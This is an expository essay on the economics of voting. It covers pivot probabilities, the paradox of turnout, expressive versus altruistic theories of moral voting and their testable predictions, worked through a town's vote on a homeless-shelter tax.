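# Collective choice when voters have moral as well as material motives

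## Two kinds of payoff from a vote

Collective choice is the study of how groups turn their members' separate wishes into one decision, through an election, a referendum, a committee vote or a jury's verdict. Most economic work on the subject assumes that a voter cares only about which option wins. A smaller literature supposes that people also get something from the act of voting. If so, someone with moral convictions may have two separate reasons to vote for the option she believes is right. She wants it to win, and she wants to have voted for it. The theories do not address whether she is correct. Tyran and Wagner (2016), in *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, trace this literature to a 1954 article by the economist James Buchanan.

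Suppose a town of 10,001 adults votes on whether each of them should pay a $100 tax to build a shelter for homeless people. Most residents think the town ought to build the shelter, and most would also quite like to keep the money. One of them, Ana, can change the outcome with her vote only if the other 10,000 residents split exactly 5,000 to 5,000.

### How often one vote decides

The chance that one person's vote changes the result is the pivot probability, p. Its size depends heavily on what one assumes about the other voters. The simplest model treats each of the n others as a coin that lands on "yes" with chance q, independently of the rest. The chance of an exact tie is then close to

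p ≈ √(2/(πn)) × (4q(1 − q))^(n/2)

If q is exactly one half, the second factor equals 1 and p falls only in proportion to 1/√n. In Ana's town that gives about 1 in 125. For any other q, the second factor is below 1 and makes p shrink exponentially as the electorate grows, as Ghalme and Meir (2024) note in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*. If q is 52%, Ana's chance drops to roughly 1 in 380,000, and with 100,000 other voters it would be about 1 in 10^37.

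People do quote numbers like that last one. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman complains of people who put the chance at 10^-90. The coin model assumes that somebody knows q, but nobody does before an election. Suppose Ana thinks every yes share between 45% and 55% is equally likely. Her p is then about 1 in 1,000, and it is inversely proportional to the number of voters, so it falls far more slowly than the coin model implies as the electorate grows.

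Gelman's post presents an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that makes this general. Ord assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. The peak is on the favourite's side, so the curve never rises between a tie and a landslide for the underdog. The underdog's chance of winning, u, is the area under this part of the curve. Because this part covers half the range of vote shares and is no higher than the curve is at the tie, the height at the tie must be at least 2u. Dividing by the number of voters gives p ≥ 2u/n. If the shelter's opponents have a 20% chance of winning, Ana's vote decides with a chance of at least 1 in 25,000. The bound is only useful when the underdog has some hope. Gelman points out that a tie among California's 15 to 20 million presidential voters is far less likely than 1 in 20 million, because everyone knows who will carry the state.

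To decide an American presidential election, a vote must decide its state, and that state must decide the national result. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two events, using state forecasts from a week before the 2008 election. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. The chance was highest, about 1 in 10 million, in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. A forecaster who posts as pakremp did the same calculation for 2016. New Hampshire had only a 4% chance of being critical to the national result, but a tie there was likely enough to give each voter about a 1 in a million chance of deciding the election. California's electoral votes had a 61% chance of being critical, but a tie there was so unlikely that each voter's chance was about 1 in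 7 billion.

Counting pivotal votes in past elections is a cruder method that needs no forecasting model. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, counted votes for candidates who tied or won by one vote. They found one such vote in every 89,000 cast in elections to the US Congress and one in every 15,000 in elections to state legislatures. These votes were rarer in larger elections.

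Recounts make little difference to the expected effect of one vote, though people often object that no single vote can decide a large election because a result that close would go to a recount. Suppose that, because of recounts, a candidate's chance of winning rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a range of a thousand votes instead of jumping at a tie. An extra vote within that range adds only a thousandth to the chance of winning, but the count is about a thousand times more likely to fall within the range than on one exact number.

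A voter's decision depends on her own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) models turnout as depending on how pivotal people think they are.

### The calculus of voting

If p is that small, why does anyone vote? The standard treatment goes back to Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), which assumes that citizens act rationally in politics, so each votes for the party they expect to benefit them most. Let B be the difference it makes to a voter whether her side wins or loses, and let c be the voting cost, which is the time, trouble or money that voting takes. The vote is worth casting if pB is greater than c.

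For a selfish voter in a large election, voting is almost never worth the trouble. Someone who stood to gain $10,000 from her candidate's victory in 2008, with a 1 in 60 million chance of casting the deciding vote, had an expected return from voting of about a sixtieth of a cent. To justify $10 worth of trouble, she would have needed to gain $600 million from the victory. Yet Ghalme and Meir put turnout in US presidential elections at around 52% to 62% over the past ninety years. The fact that so many people vote anyway is called the turnout puzzle, or paradox of voting.

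If everybody reasoned this way and stayed at home, a single vote would decide the election and be worth casting. Whether this effect can sustain turnout depends on the equilibrium, a pattern of votes in which no voter would do better by acting differently, given how the others act. In Ghalme and Meir's version, each voter compares her cost with p, which depends on how many others vote and how close the race is. In equilibrium, everyone whose cost is below a certain cut-off votes, and the resulting turnout produces the p that justifies that cut-off. Such an equilibrium always exists. But when voters judge p correctly, the cut-off approaches zero as the electorate grows, so that in the limit only people for whom voting is no net burden still vote. Sizeable turnout survives in their model only if voters overestimate their chance of being pivotal.

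The argument that voting isn't worthwhile also depends partly on assuming that voters are selfish. If a voter counts what the result means for everybody else, B grows with the population, and Gelman argues that voting can then be worthwhile in a close, high-stakes election.

William Riker and Peter Ordeshook took a different way out in 1968. They added a term D for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen, so that the reward for voting became

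R = pB − c + D

and a person votes if R is positive. Since p does not multiply D, duty can fill the gap left by a vanishing pB however large the electorate. It can also fill any other gap, which is the standard complaint. If a theorist may add as much D as the facts require, no level of turnout could ever embarrass the theory. *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), in which one of the two looks back on their article of the same name, concedes that the term raised the question whether they had rescued rationality by making it a tautology. By that account duty was never the main point. They had wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how competitive an election is.

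D is also incomplete, because civic duty may explain why people go to the polls but not how they vote. Goodin and Roberts made this point in *The Ethical Voter* (1975) and noted the usual presumption that people then vote their own interests. That presumption is odd, because it implies that citizens who go to the polls out of a sense of obligation ignore it when they choose how to vote.

### Payoffs from the result and payoffs from the act

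Ana's choice needs a finer accounting than B and D provide. Start with the material payoff, x, which is what a voter gains in money or goods if the selfish option wins instead of the moral one. For Ana x is the $100 of tax she keeps if the measure fails. (It is a net figure. If the shelter would somehow add $30 to the value of her house, x would be $70.)

She also cares whether homeless people in her town have somewhere to sleep. The value she places on the shelter being built, whoever brings it about, is her outcome-based moral payoff, δ. Suppose δ is $40. She would get the full $40 even if she were too ill to vote and the measure passed without her.

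She also gets value from having voted yes, which is her expressive payoff, d. She keeps this even if the measure loses by two thousand votes, and she would miss out on it if she voted no and the shelter were built anyway. It may be small, perhaps fifty cents. Like Riker and Ordeshook's D, it does not depend on p, and the two are easy to confuse, but she gets D for turning out, whichever box she marks, and d only for marking a particular one.

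Both x and δ depend on the result, so a voter who knows that her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it should divide both by a million. She should not discount d, because she gets it whatever the result.

Tyran and Wagner warn that the distinction between moral and selfish motives is separate from the one between expressive and instrumental voting, where "instrumental" is the economists' word for voting purely to affect which option wins. Experimenters often combine the two for convenience, setting up a choice in which the selfish option is the instrumental one and the generous option the expressive one. But an altruist can be purely instrumental if she votes to give money to the poor because she wants them to have it, and would vote the same way whatever her chance of deciding the outcome. A voter can also be expressive without any moral motive. Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan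 compared expressive voters to the crowd at a match, who cheer to show their loyalty and do not suppose that the cheering will win the game. A partisan who votes for his party in this way gets a payoff from the act of voting that has nothing to do with right and wrong.

One can therefore learn very little about a voter's motive from a single generous vote. Ana could vote yes because δ is large or because d is small. To tell which, one has to change p and see whether her vote changes.

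### What follows if voters care only about results

Suppose that d is zero for everyone, that there are two options, and that voters care only about which option wins, whether for selfish or altruistic reasons. Four predictions follow, which are the standard results of the field. Theories of moral voting matter largely because each prediction can fail once people value the act of voting itself.

1. Each voter votes for the option she prefers. If her vote does not decide, it makes no difference to the result, and if it does decide, voting for the other side hands her the result she likes less. Voting for her favourite can therefore help and can never hurt, which game theorists express by calling it weakly dominant. She needs no opinion about what others will do. With three or more options this breaks down, since she may do better to desert a hopeless favourite.

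2. A unanimous preference prevails. If every resident of the town would, all things considered, rather keep the $100 than have the shelter, every vote cast is a no and the tax fails. This is how majority voting satisfies the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto: if every member prefers one option to another, the group should not choose the other. The result leans on the first prediction more than it seems to. Equilibrium alone does not deliver it, because if all 10,001 residents voted for a tax that none of them wanted, no single one could change the result by switching, and so none would do better by voting differently. Theorists rule that case out by assuming that nobody casts a vote that can only hurt her. (Gordon Tullock's example of a group that votes for a charitable gift none of its members would make alone is the classic challenge.)

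3. The pivot probability does not change how anyone who votes will vote. Ana's expected gain from voting yes rather than no is p(δ − x). With δ at $40 and x at $100 that is a loss whether p is 1 or one in a billion, because p alters the size of the number and never its sign. What p can change is who turns up. If opponents of the shelter find the trip to the polls cheaper than supporters do, a fall in p will shift the vote shares without a single person having changed her mind, so an honest test has to look at how people vote given that they vote. There is a second catch. At a p of 1 in 380,000, marking the wrong box costs Ana less than a fiftieth of a cent in expectation. Tyran and Wagner point out that instrumental voters become nearly indifferent as p falls, and if care takes effort they may simply make more mistakes, which an experimenter could then take for expressive voting.

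4. Larger groups of informed voters judge better. This concerns questions with a right answer, such as whether a defendant is guilty or which of two policies will work. In Ghalme and Meir's statement of the Condorcet jury theorem, each voter independently backs the better of two options with a probability above one half, and the chance that the majority picks it then tends to certainty as the group grows. The theorem takes for granted that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote has nothing to do with which side a person is on. Ghalme and Meir show how much rests on that. If only those who find voting no net burden turn up, the winner in a large electorate is whichever side has more of such people, even if most of the population prefers the other.

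## The expressive theory: a moral vote is cheap when it rarely decides

If voters care only about results, the probability that their vote is decisive doesn't affect which option they vote for. In 1971, Gordon Tullock gave a reason to doubt this. *The charity of the uncharitable* (reprinted as Tullock 1983) begins with the two explanations economists usually gave at the time for why democracies tax people to help the poor. Either the well-off use the state to make gifts, or the poor use their votes to obtain transfers.

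Tullock considered a different sort of donor, a man who refuses a charity's request for $100 but may well vote for a tax that takes the same $100 from him, taxes everyone else too, and gives the money to the charity. Refusing the request saves him $100 for certain, but voting no saves him $100 only if his ballot decides the result, which it almost never does. Voting yes therefore lets him do something that feels charitable at a tiny expected cost. The low-cost theory holds that people vote more morally as p, the probability that their vote is decisive, falls, because a moral vote then costs them less in expectation.

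### What a voter gives up

In 1984, Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan developed the idea into a general account of voting, comparing voters to cheering spectators. Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky then wrote the theory's main book, *Democracy and Decision* (1993). According to the reading notes on Wikisum, the book argues from logic rather than evidence, and its targets include rent control and minimum wages, which need not serve the median voter's own interest. *Expressive voting and electoral equilibrium* (Brennan and Hamlin 1998) contrasts the theory with the mainstream view, which treats a vote much like a choice in a market.

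Lomasky's "The Booth and Consequences", published in the libertarian magazine *Reason* before the 1992 presidential election, gives a short version for general readers. It compares what shoppers and voters give up when they choose. Someone who spends a dollar on a can of beans gives up whatever else the dollar would have bought. A voter chooses a ballot but can't choose the winner, so by voting for one candidate she gives up only the other candidate's value to her multiplied by p, the probability that her vote decides the election.

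Because one vote rarely decides the result, other reasons for voting matter more. Lomasky adds the example of get-well cards to that of a cheering crowd. People value sending a card for its own sake, and would do so even if patients who got cards recovered slightly faster.

Lomasky's example is a referendum on taxing everybody $100 for foreign aid. The money goes abroad so that no voter can hope to receive any of it. Suppose p, the probability that one vote decides the result, is 1 in 10,000, which is high for a real election. A yes vote then has an expected cost of one cent. If each voter gets a dollar's worth of satisfaction from expressing support for the poor, they all vote yes, although each would have rejected the tax if the decision had been hers alone.

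The same calculation applies to Ana's vote on the homeless shelter. With x at $100, δ at $40 and d at 50 cents, the shelter would leave her $60 worse off, so she would reject it if the choice were hers alone. If the town were evenly split, so that p was about 1 in 125, a yes vote would cost her 48 cents in expectation. That is two cents less than d, so she would vote yes. If p were 1 in 1,000, a yes vote would cost her only six cents in expectation.

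The theory gets this result without assuming that people who go to the polls out of duty turn selfish in the booth, a presumption that Lomasky likens to schizophrenia. The civics-book picture also assumes a change in motives, with people putting their own interests aside when they act as citizens. In the expressive theory, Ana wants the same things in the shop, at home and in the booth, but what she gives up by acting on them differs.

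Because a single vote rarely decides an election, people can also express malicious motives by voting, at little personal sacrifice. Lomasky's Reason article gives the example of a bigoted shopkeeper who serves black customers because turning them away would cost him money. It then describes a German voter in 1933 who dislikes Jews and would never make the sacrifices needed to persecute them himself, but can express his dislike by voting Nazi without giving anything up. Lomasky even suspects, though he admits this is speculation, that the secret ballot favours malice over kindness, because a generous voter loses the thanks she might otherwise have received while a spiteful one escapes blame and retaliation. The calculation only requires d to attach to the act of voting, whether or not the cause is decent.

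### From a price to a prediction

Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009), in *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, turned this argument into a model with exact thresholds and let voters abstain. A group chooses between a moral option, A, and a selfish one, B. Only some members can vote. Under A, everybody receives about $1. Under B, those who can vote receive $1 plus a premium of x, and the others receive nothing. In the model, A is the moral option because its total payoff is larger and more equally shared.

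Each voter can vote for A, vote for B or abstain, and voting costs c. The organiser then draws one of the n voters at random. Her vote decides the outcome, or a coin toss does if she abstained. This random-dictator rule fixes p, the probability that a given vote is decisive, at exactly 1/n, so nobody has to guess how close the race will be.

A voter's choice affects the result only if the organiser draws her. Everything that can happen otherwise is the same whatever she does, so it drops out of the comparison. That leaves the following payoffs:

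- voting for A: pδ + d − c
- voting for B: px − c
- abstaining: p(x + δ)/2

Subtracting one line from another gives the thresholds. She would rather vote for A than for B if

d ≥ p(x − δ)

She would rather vote for A than abstain if

d − c ≥ p(x − δ)/2

And she would rather vote for B than abstain if

p(x − δ)/2 ≥ c

The quantity x − δ is her net loss when the moral option wins. If δ is bigger than x, she is an altruist who wants A to win, and if she votes, she votes for A at any p. The theory is about voters for whom δ ≤ x. The halves appear because an abstainer has an even chance of getting either option, so voting changes the odds only half as much as switching sides would.

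Suppose a voter has x = 25 cents, c = 10 cents and d = 12 cents, and cares about the result only for its effect on her own money, so δ = 0. Her payoffs below are in cents and leave out the part that is the same whatever she does.

| Number of voters | Vote A | Vote B | Abstain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 12.5 | B |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.3 | abstain |
| 3 | 2.0 | −1.7 | 4.2 | abstain |
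| 6 | 2.0 | −5.8 | 2.1 | abstain |
| 7 | 2.0 | −6.4 | 1.8 | A |
| 100 | 2.0 | −9.8 | 0.1 | A |

When she decides alone, she takes the money. In groups of two to six she abstains, because she does better by saving the 10 cents and leaving the outcome to the coin. In groups of seven or more she votes for A, the moral option. If she had to vote, she would choose A in any group of three or more.

A person's behavior depends on how d compares with the other amounts, as Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2006) worked out in a draft of the same paper. With these values of x and c, a voter whose d is above 25 cents votes for A even when she alone decides. If d is between 20 and 25 cents, she switches from B to A as her chance of deciding falls, without ever abstaining. If d is between 10 and 20 cents, she follows the pattern in the table. If d is below 10 cents, it doesn't cover the cost of voting,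 so she never votes for A. She votes for B when she decides alone and otherwise abstains.

A larger electorate can therefore help the moral option in two ways. Through the preference effect, people who still vote change sides because p(x − δ) falls below their d. Through the turnout effect, people with a small d stop voting, so those with a large d make up a growing share of the electorate. Suppose there are 100 voters, of whom 20 are like the woman in the table and 80 care only about money. Any of them, deciding alone, would choose B. When all 100 can vote, voting for B would gain each of the selfish 80 an eighth of a cent and cost them 10 cents, so they stay at home and every ballot is for A. A then wins 60% of the time with the random draw, and would win by 20 votes to none under ordinary majority rule.

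A wins only because the small nuisance of going to the polls keeps the 80 at home. If voting took no effort, they would turn out and A would lose a majority vote by 80 to 20. As the 2006 draft acknowledges, the preference effect alone can't win an election when most people have no d.

In their 2009 paper, Feddersen and colleagues use "moral bias" to mean that the option that voters consider morally superior wins more often in large electorates than in small ones with the same mix of preferences. The 2006 draft made the stronger claim that such options would probably win even when most eligible voters preferred something else. The 2009 definition is easier to test because it compares two electorates that differ only in size, and the paper reports laboratory evidence consistent with this effect.

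### The assumption that does the work

In the table, the payoff from voting for A stays at two cents however large the group becomes, and the result depends on this. If d instead shrank in proportion to p, so that d = kp for some fixed k, then p would cancel from the first threshold, leaving k ≥ x − δ, and the size of the electorate would not affect how anyone voted.

The preference effect holds even if d shrinks as the electorate grows, provided it shrinks more slowly than p. If d fell with the square root of p, for example, it would still exceed p(x − δ) in a large enough electorate. The turnout effect, however, requires d to stay above c, because voting costs the same 10 cents in an electorate of ten or of ten million. If d falls below c, the moral voters will stay at home along with the selfish ones.

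The satisfaction of casting a moral vote, d, may hold up even when p, the chance that the vote is decisive, is small. People value cheering and get-well cards without expecting results. But a vote is also part of a decision. If people take satisfaction in a moral vote only to the extent that they feel responsible for the outcome, d might fall about as fast as p.

### Where does the extra payoff come from?

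The obvious complaint about d is that it is ad hoc, since it explains a vote against the voter's own interest by saying that she got something out of it. In the 1990s, the political scientists Donald Green and Ian Shapiro criticized rational choice theory in general for after-the-fact repairs of this kind. *Voting Expressively* (Borah 2019) takes up a narrower complaint, that theorists add a term to the voter's payoffs without explaining where it comes from, and so imply that it is peculiar to voting.

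In one respect d is less open to the charge than Riker and Ordeshook's D, which can be made to fit any level of turnout. If d is constant, a voter must change sides at p = d/(x − δ), so one observed switch determines how she should vote in groups of every other size. If voters moved towards the selfish option as p fell, that would count against the theory. If the theorist lets d vary from case to case, the charge applies to d as well.

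Borah's own reply begins with an experiment that involves no voting. In the probabilistic dictator game, a player holds $20 that she cannot split, but she can give another person any chance she likes of receiving the whole sum. Many players give away a small chance. If they cared only about results, those who preferred to keep the $20 would keep it for certain. A payoff that comes only from voting can't explain their choice either.

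Borah proposes that people judge a risky choice partly by how it turns out and partly by how generous it was to have made it, and that they distort the odds when they judge its generosity. They overweight small chances, so giving someone a 1% chance feels much better than giving none. They also underweight large ones, so a 99% chance feels clearly worse than certainty. Write φ(μ) for the weight that a chance of μ receives in this moral judgement, and σ, between 0 and 1, for how much the voter cares about the choice itself. Suppose the moral option would win with chance μ if she voted against it and μ + p if she voted for it. In this report's notation, Borah's voter backs it if

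σδ[φ(μ + p) − φ(μ) − p] ≥ p(x − δ)

The right-hand side is the same price as before. The left-hand side replaces d and is zero if δ is zero, so a voter gets nothing from supporting a cause unless she cares to some extent whether it succeeds. This differs from the case of the woman in the table, whose d had no connection with the result.

Borah illustrates the dictator game with σ at three quarters and a weighting curve on which a 1% chance counts as about 20%, a 10% chance as about 36% and an even chance as about 62%. Suppose Ana has those values, with x at $100 and δ at $40 as before, and the town decides by random draw when everybody else plans to vote no. With two voters, a yes costs her $30 and is worth $3.70 to her. With ten, it costs $6 and is worth $7.69, so she votes yes. With a hundred, it costs 60 cents and is worth $5.64. The payoff from voting yes shrinks once p is small, but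 much more slowly than the cost. The 2009 model has to assume this, while Borah derives it from the shape of φ.

Borah proves that if identical voters all prefer B, the only symmetric equilibrium is for everyone to vote for B in small enough groups and for A in large enough ones. Caring about others does not always lead to moral voting. In the same vote, Borah finds that people who dislike inequality, both in final outcomes and in the chances people have beforehand, vote for B whatever the size of the group. In another experiment, players who gave anything gave more when the recipient got the money for certain than when the gift only bought the recipient a chance of a prize, although the expected amounts were the same. Inequality aversion predicts equal gifts instead. On Borah's account, giving somebody a chance lets people feel generous while giving less.

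However, the weighting curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and fairly flat in between, so raising the shelter's chance from 50% to 51% counts for only about half a point in Ana's moral judgement. The left-hand side is then negative, and she votes no however small p is. Borah's theory therefore predicts moral voting when the moral option is almost sure to lose or almost sure to win, but not in a large, close contest. With a constant d, closeness matters only through p. An experiment could test these different predictions.

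It also matters which judgement the distortion affects. Borah shows what happens if voters in the 2009 model overweight small chances in general, and not just when they assess their own generosity. Suppose Ana, with her original 50 cents of expressive payoff, treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding as if it were 1 in 100. The price of a yes rises from six cents to 60 cents, and she votes no. Overweighting then delays moral bias until the electorate is larger, whereas in Borah's own theory it produces the bias. Borah offers the idea that the moral judgement alone distorts the odds as a hypothesis, so something of the original complaint survives, though the hypothesis now applies to gifts and gambles as well as to votes. (The same arithmetic makes trouble for anyone who explains turnout by saying that people overestimate their chance of being pivotal. The more they overestimate it, the more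 a moral vote seems to cost them.)

### Which payoffs are expressive?

This leaves open where the payoff d comes from. Hamlin and Jennings (2011), in *Expressive Political Behaviour*, argue that it comes from the meaning of an act. Eating a favourite fruit also gives pleasure directly, but that is ordinary consumption because the eater isn't expressing anything. An expressive payoff must also be able to motivate someone to act. A man who hits his thumb with a hammer expresses pain by crying out, but he didn't swing the hammer in order to express it.

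They find the theory's usual comparisons inadequate. The comparison with cheering explains why someone might bother to express support, but no Manchester United supporter cheers for the other side just because his cheering won't affect the result. Dinner-party conversation, another of Brennan and Lomasky's comparisons, does show people backing positions that they would not act on, but the number of people who express a view there does not decide anything. Tullock's voter both supports something he would not choose and has that support counted towards a decision.

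Hamlin and Jennings do not make a tiny p part of the definition, either. A person deciding alone may still choose what she thinks right over what serves her if the expressive value is high enough, much as a voter in the 2009 model does when her d exceeds x. Adding voters shifts the balance further towards expression. Hamlin and Jennings would also include both kinds of motive in one calculation instead of treating them as rival theories of voting.

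Hillman (2009), in *Expressive behavior in economics and politics*, defines the field more narrowly. People get expressive utility from confirming an identity, such as being generous, that they have chosen to please themselves or others. The identity need not be accurate. Hillman calls behaviour deceptive when it depends on not being decisive, and gives the example of two taxpayers who must both agree before they pay for a transfer to a third person. Each gets 1 from voting yes and loses 2 if the transfer goes ahead. In both equilibria where neither randomises, one votes yes and the other votes no. The yes voter gets 1 and loses nothing, because the no vote blocks the transfer.

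Hamlin and Jennings agree that identity matters, but they think expressive payoffs also have other sources, including duty and morality. This disagreement affects how one interprets Ana's yes vote. In Hillman's account, voters may have no real wish to share their money, and voting lets them pose as people who do. For Hamlin and Jennings, Ana's vote and the choice she would make alone each show part of what she wants, so they don't treat the vote as a distortion of her true preference. The model does not favor either interpretation, since d is the same number in both.

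Hamlin and Jennings also require an audience, which is a problem when the ballot is secret. If Ana mainly wants her neighbours to think well of her, she could vote no and tell them she voted yes. They answer that a person can be her own audience, and that someone who means to argue for the shelter in public may need to vote for it to speak with integrity. This explanation fits people who dislike lying, and it makes d depend on how much they dislike it.

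The economist Bryan Caplan also starts from the small p. His theory of rational irrationality holds that some false beliefs are pleasant to have, and that people indulge in more of them when mistakes do them little harm. The expected harm to a voter who is wrong about rent control is p times the harm that her mistake could do her, which is next to nothing, so she has little reason to give up a belief she likes. Caplan found that people without training in economics hold beliefs that differ systematically from those of people with it. Hamlin and Jennings report that he carefully distinguishes his theory from the expressive one. Caplan's voter thinks that a feel-good policy will work, whereas an expressive voter votes for it knowing that it won't.

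Changing p would not easily distinguish the two theories, because a higher p increases the expected loss from voting on a false belief as well as from voting expressively. Hamlin and Jennings suggest observing how voters respond to better information. Rationally irrational voters might quickly change their positions, while people expressing sincerely held values should keep theirs. This test may not work if Hillman is right that expressive voters resist facts that would spoil an identity they enjoy, because both kinds of voter might then ignore the information.

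## The altruist's vote: caring about the result for everyone

On the expressive theory, Ana gets something from marking yes and gives up almost nothing by doing so. A plainer explanation is that she wants the town to build the shelter and votes to bring that about. One vote rarely decides the result, but when it does, it affects everybody, so even a tiny chance of doing that much good may be worth a trip to the polls.

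### A small chance of helping many people

Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan worked this out in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). In the calculus of voting, B is the difference the result makes to the voter. They add the difference it makes to everyone else. Suppose N other people would gain b each on average if her side won, and she gives a dollar of theirs a weight of α compared with a dollar of her own. Voting is then worthwhile if

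p(B + αNb) > c

In a large election pB is close to zero, but the other part, pNαb, need not be, because it is multiplied by N. If the race looks reasonably close, p is about K/n, where n is the number of people who vote and K depends on the forecast. When every vote share between 45% and 55% is equally likely, K is 10. If t is turnout, so that n = tN, the altruist's expected gain is about Kαb/t, which does not depend on the size of the electorate.

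Suppose electing the right president would be worth $1,000 to the average citizen, and α is 0.001, so that the voter would give up $1 only if it brought others $1,000. Even with so little altruism, her vote is worth $20 to her at 50% turnout, whether the country has one million people or a hundred million.

Turnout also corrects itself in this model, because the gain from voting rises as fewer people vote. If people's voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $40, and a vote is worth $20 when half the population votes, then the half with costs below $20 will vote. Özgür Evren (2012) reached a similar result in a full equilibrium model in which some voters are altruists and nobody knows how many. That uncertainty keeps p from collapsing, so turnout stays substantial however large the electorate gets.

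The title of Richard Jankowski's 2002 paper, "Buying a Lottery Ticket to Help the Poor", summarizes the idea. Gelman (2009), in *"Rationality" does not imply "self-interested"*, made the same comparison in arguing against a writer who had called it irrational to vote in order to make a difference. The economist John Quiggin recalled on the blog Crooked Timber (2005) that he had been making the argument for years. He had drafted a paper on it with Geoffrey Brennan, the co-founder of the expressive theory, but the two never quite agreed.

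James Fowler tested the idea in *Altruism and Turnout* (2006). He measured altruism by how much people gave away in a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another, and compared this with whether they voted in real elections. Generous people with a strong attachment to a party were much more likely to vote than selfish people or generous people without a party. This fits the theory, since an altruist has a reason to vote only if she thinks one side would do others more good. It fits the expressive theory nearly as well, because generous partisans may also get the most satisfaction from voting itself.

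### Why a larger electorate changes an altruist's vote

Altruism also affects which way people vote. So far, Ana's δ has been fixed at $40. For an altruist of this kind, δ equals αNb, so it grows with the number of people who benefit, while her own loss, x, stays the same.

Suppose option A costs the voter $100 and gives every other citizen $10, while option B changes nothing. Her α is again 0.001, and she has no expressive payoff.

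| Other citizens | Their total gain | What it is worth to her (δ) | Her own loss (x) | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $100 | B |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $100 | $100 | either |
| 1,000,000 | $10 million | $10,000 | $100 | A |

The altruist votes for B in a town of a thousand and for A in a nation of a million, though nothing about her has changed. An electorate of people like her would show moral bias as Feddersen and colleagues define it. More moral voting in larger electorates is therefore not enough to support the low-cost theory.

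The two theories differ over why she switches. Her expected gain from voting for A instead of B is

p(αNb − x)

As with any voter who cares only about results, the probability p that her vote is decisive can't change which way she votes. In the nation of a million, she would vote for A even if she were certain to decide the outcome and certain to lose the $100.

A second voter cares only about her own money, apart from one cent of satisfaction she gets from voting for A. She chooses A once p × $100 falls to a cent, which happens when p is 1 in 10,000. If p is one divided by the number of voters, as in a random-dictator vote, she and the altruist both switch in an electorate of about 10,000. Comparing small elections with large ones therefore cannot tell them apart, and one has to vary p separately from the number of people who stand to gain.

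| People who stand to gain | Chance of deciding | Altruist | Expressive voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | B | B |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | A | A |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | B | A |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | A | B |

An organiser could produce the third row by drawing one ballot from a thousand and acting on it only one time in a thousand. An unrelated lottery would decide the result the rest of the time. To produce the fourth row, a thousand citizens could vote on behalf of a million. The cleanest test of the low-cost theory varies only p and keeps the number of people who gain fixed. If people vote more morally as p falls, altruism of this kind can't be the reason.

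The altruist's switch also depends on what is on the ballot. If Ana's town is voting on one shelter for a hundred homeless people, δ stays at $40 whether the town has 10,000 taxpayers or 100,000. δ grows with the town only if a bigger town would help more people.

Altruism can even explain why Tullock's man refuses to give $100 but votes for a tax of the same amount. Suppose he thinks a dollar does twice as much good for the poor as for a taxpayer, and his α is 0.001. His own gift would do $200 worth of good, which he values at 20 cents, so he keeps his money. A $100 tax on a million people does $200 million worth of good and costs the taxpayers $100 million. He values the net gain at $100,000, so he would vote for the tax even if he alone decided. Tullock says the man votes for the tax because the vote costs him almost nothing, whereas on this account he does so because it might secure a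 million contributions for the price of his own.

A higher turnout among altruists could help option A too. If p is 10 divided by the number of voters, a vote in the nation of a million is worth about 10 cents to the altruist in the first table and a tenth of a cent to a selfish supporter of B. If the trouble of voting is equivalent to losing one cent, the altruist votes and the selfish supporter of B stays home.

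### Do moral voters aim at the result?

The political theorist Gerry Mackie criticizes the expressive theory in "An Examination of the Expressive Theory of Voting". The theory appeals largely because voting to affect the result seems absurd. Voting for that reason seems absurd only if voters are selfish and only a decisive vote matters, and Mackie disputes both claims in his work on the rationality of voting. In *Rational Ignorance and Beyond*, Mackie (2008) also attacks the related idea that citizens lack competence because they are rarely pivotal. According to a short notice of his *Au-delà de l'ignorance rationnelle*, he holds that voters are informed and act in the general interest.

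If Mackie is right, his argument weakens the economists' model of the selfish voter more than the expressive theory, because Brennan and Lomasky also expect public-spirited votes. They and Mackie disagree over whether the voter would still support the public good if her vote were sure to count. In *Voting*, a review of the French volume that includes Mackie's essay, Mineur (2013) even takes him to accept that the wish to express a preference is one reason for voting.

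In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), the psychologist Jonathan Baron wrote that because voting takes little effort, it favours moral or expressive motives over self-interest. By 2010 he was presenting survey evidence against the expressive view, in which people with moral values at stake said they aimed to affect the outcome and not merely to voice those values. This is direct evidence about what voters think they are doing, but the votes were hypothetical and the motives were self-reported. People may prefer to think of themselves as trying to change things. They may also not know how they would vote if p were a thousand times larger, which is what the theories disagree about.

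A voter who aims at the result may not be an altruist. Baron separates altruistic goals, which depend on what other people want for themselves, from moralistic goals, which concern how others should behave whatever they want. Someone who votes to ban a drug because she finds its use repugnant has a moralistic goal, and she may care a great deal whether the ban passes. Baron's experiments suggested that people sometimes want to impose such values even when they agree that the consequences are worse. He also suggests that moralistic goals may depend less on the number of people involved. If so, δ is roughly constant for these voters, and they would vote the same way in a village and a nation.

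### Weak points

The argument requires that p, the chance that one vote decides the election, fall no faster than about 1/N as the number of voters N grows. In a lopsided race it falls much faster. Jason Brennan, a philosopher who doubts that there is a duty to vote, gave an extreme example in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). One candidate is worth $33 billion more to the country than the other and has 50.5% support among some 122 million voters. If each voter is modeled as a coin flip with a 50.5% chance of favoring that candidate, a single vote has an expected value of about 10^-2650 dollars.

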